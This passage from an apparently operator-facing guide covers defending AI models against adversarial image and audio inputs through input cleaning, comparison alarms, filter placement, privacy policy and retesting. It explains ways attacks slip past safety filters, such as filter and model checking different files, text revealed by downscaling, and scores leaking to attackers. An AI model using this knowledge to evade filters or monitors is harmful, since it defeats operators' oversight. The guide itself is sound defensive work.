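- Asking the user to confirm interrupts 9,999 ordinary requests. It can stop an injection if the question shows the planned action, such as "Send the minutes to this address?". It doesn't stop a jailbreak, because the attacker will simply confirm.
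- Human review at two minutes per alarm takes about 336 hours, or 3.7 hours for each real attack. Reviewers need to see both outputs, since they may not notice the perturbation.
- Using the cleaned output loses much of the benefit of keeping the original. If a classifier's alarm goes off whenever the two labels differ, users get exactly the same labels as if the service had cleaned everything.

An alarm is more useful when it applies only to risky requests. Suppose 2% of ordinary requests lead to a sensitive action, such as a payment, and all 100 attacks try to trigger such an action. Checking only these requests gives about 200 false alarms and 90 correct ones, so 31% of the alarms are real.

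A second detector with the same error rates would leave 81 real alarms and about 100 false ones if the two detectors made independent mistakes, but a blurry receipt that triggers one comparison will often trigger another.

### Official guidance

MITRE revised its ATLAS entry on cleaning in July 2026 and now calls it "Predictive AI Input Restoration", where predictive AI means systems such as classifiers. MITRE recommends preprocessing inputs with methods such as compression, denoising and feature squeezing to remove or disrupt perturbations, and testing these methods against attackers who account for the preprocessing. The entry cites no studies, so it isn't evidence that the methods work.

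The third-party site PromptRiskDB has what appears to be the older advice to operators, which was to preprocess all data that a deployed model receives. The revised advice fits the experimental results better because it applies only to predictive AI and adds the adaptive test.

A separate ATLAS entry on detecting adversarial inputs to predictive AI includes consistency checks among its methods. For generative AI, MITRE recommends guardrails such as screening prompts, checking tool calls and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. The guardrails entry does not mention compressing or denoising images and sound. It cites an industry risk list and companies' product guidance, but no tests of cleaning.

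*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks and mitigations from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines terms that can help an operator describe the attacker before testing. *Mitigating Evasion Attack*, a chapter in an eCampusOntario open textbook, lists three kinds of defence that have proved resilient: training on attacked inputs, randomised smoothing and formal verification. It does not list input cleaning, although randomised smoothing is a related method that adds noise to many copies of an input and takes a vote among the results.

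### Order of steps

1. Check the file's type and size, and decode it once in an isolated process, because a malformed file can attack the decoder itself.
2. Normalise the input. For images, this includes correcting the rotation and shrinking the picture safely. For audio, it includes setting the loudness and sampling rate.
3. Clean the normalised version.
4. Save the result and send that exact file to both the safety filter and the model.

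The last step matters because the filter can miss an attack if it checks a different file from the one the model receives. If the filter checks a cleaned image but the model receives the original, a perturbation removed by cleaning can still reach the model. If the filter checks the full-size image and the model receives a smaller one, the filter can miss text that appears only after shrinking. The operator can log a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file, at both points and stop the request if the hashes differ. When cleaning involves random noise, running it separately for the filter and the model produces two different files.

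With a comparison alarm, the filter has to check the original because the model's answer is based on it. The model also processes the hostile input before the alarm can go off, so the system must withhold the answer and block all tool calls until it has compared both outputs. This means it can't show the answer word by word as the model writes it.

### Originals, notices and resubmission

Operators need some originals to investigate complaints and repeat tests, but photos and voice recordings can reveal faces, health problems and other people's conversations. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets organisations keep identifiable personal data only as long as its purpose requires. A practical policy is to delete most originals after a short, fixed complaint period, restrict access to the rest, and ask permission before adding any to a test set. Scores and software versions can often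 stay in the logs longer if they can't be linked to anyone.

The service should tell users how it changes their files and what may be lost, with a notice such as "We compress photos before the assistant reads them, so small print may be unclear." After an alarm, a message such as "We couldn't read this reliably" is fairer than an accusation, because almost everyone who triggers the alarm is innocent.

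The message should also suggest an alternative, such as taking a closer photo, uploading the original document, typing the text or contacting a person. Resubmitted files must go through the same checks, with a limit on attempts, because attackers can resubmit too. MITRE also advises returning no more output than the application needs, which may mean withholding confidence scores. The alarm score should stay private too, because an attacker could use either score to improve an input step by step.

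### Retesting and removal

A threshold is valid only for one combination of model, cleaning step and software library. The detector that He and colleagues attacked used a threshold of 0.3076 for handwritten digits, while Xu and colleagues' later version, with a different classifier, used 0.0029.

After any change, the operator should repeat the paired tests on ordinary inputs, the tests for each user group and the adaptive attack. Rerunning attacks saved from the old system is not enough, because they may fail on the new model for reasons unrelated to cleaning. If a rented model can change without notice, the operator should run a small fixed test set every day.

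The alarm rate also needs watching. If it rises from 1% to 2% in the service described above, there will be about 10,000 more alarms, far more than 100 attacks could cause. A new phone camera or a library update is a more likely cause than an attack, unless someone is flooding the service.

The operator should decide before launch what would justify removing the cleaning step or alarm. Good reasons include:

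- An informed attack succeeds about as often with it as without it.
- The loss for any user group exceeds the agreed limit, and no milder setting fixes this.
- A new model resists the same attacks without it.
- Another control, such as confirmation before payments, already prevents the harm it was meant to stop.

A period without confirmed attacks is weaker grounds for removal, because the step may have deterred attackers or the alarm may have missed them.
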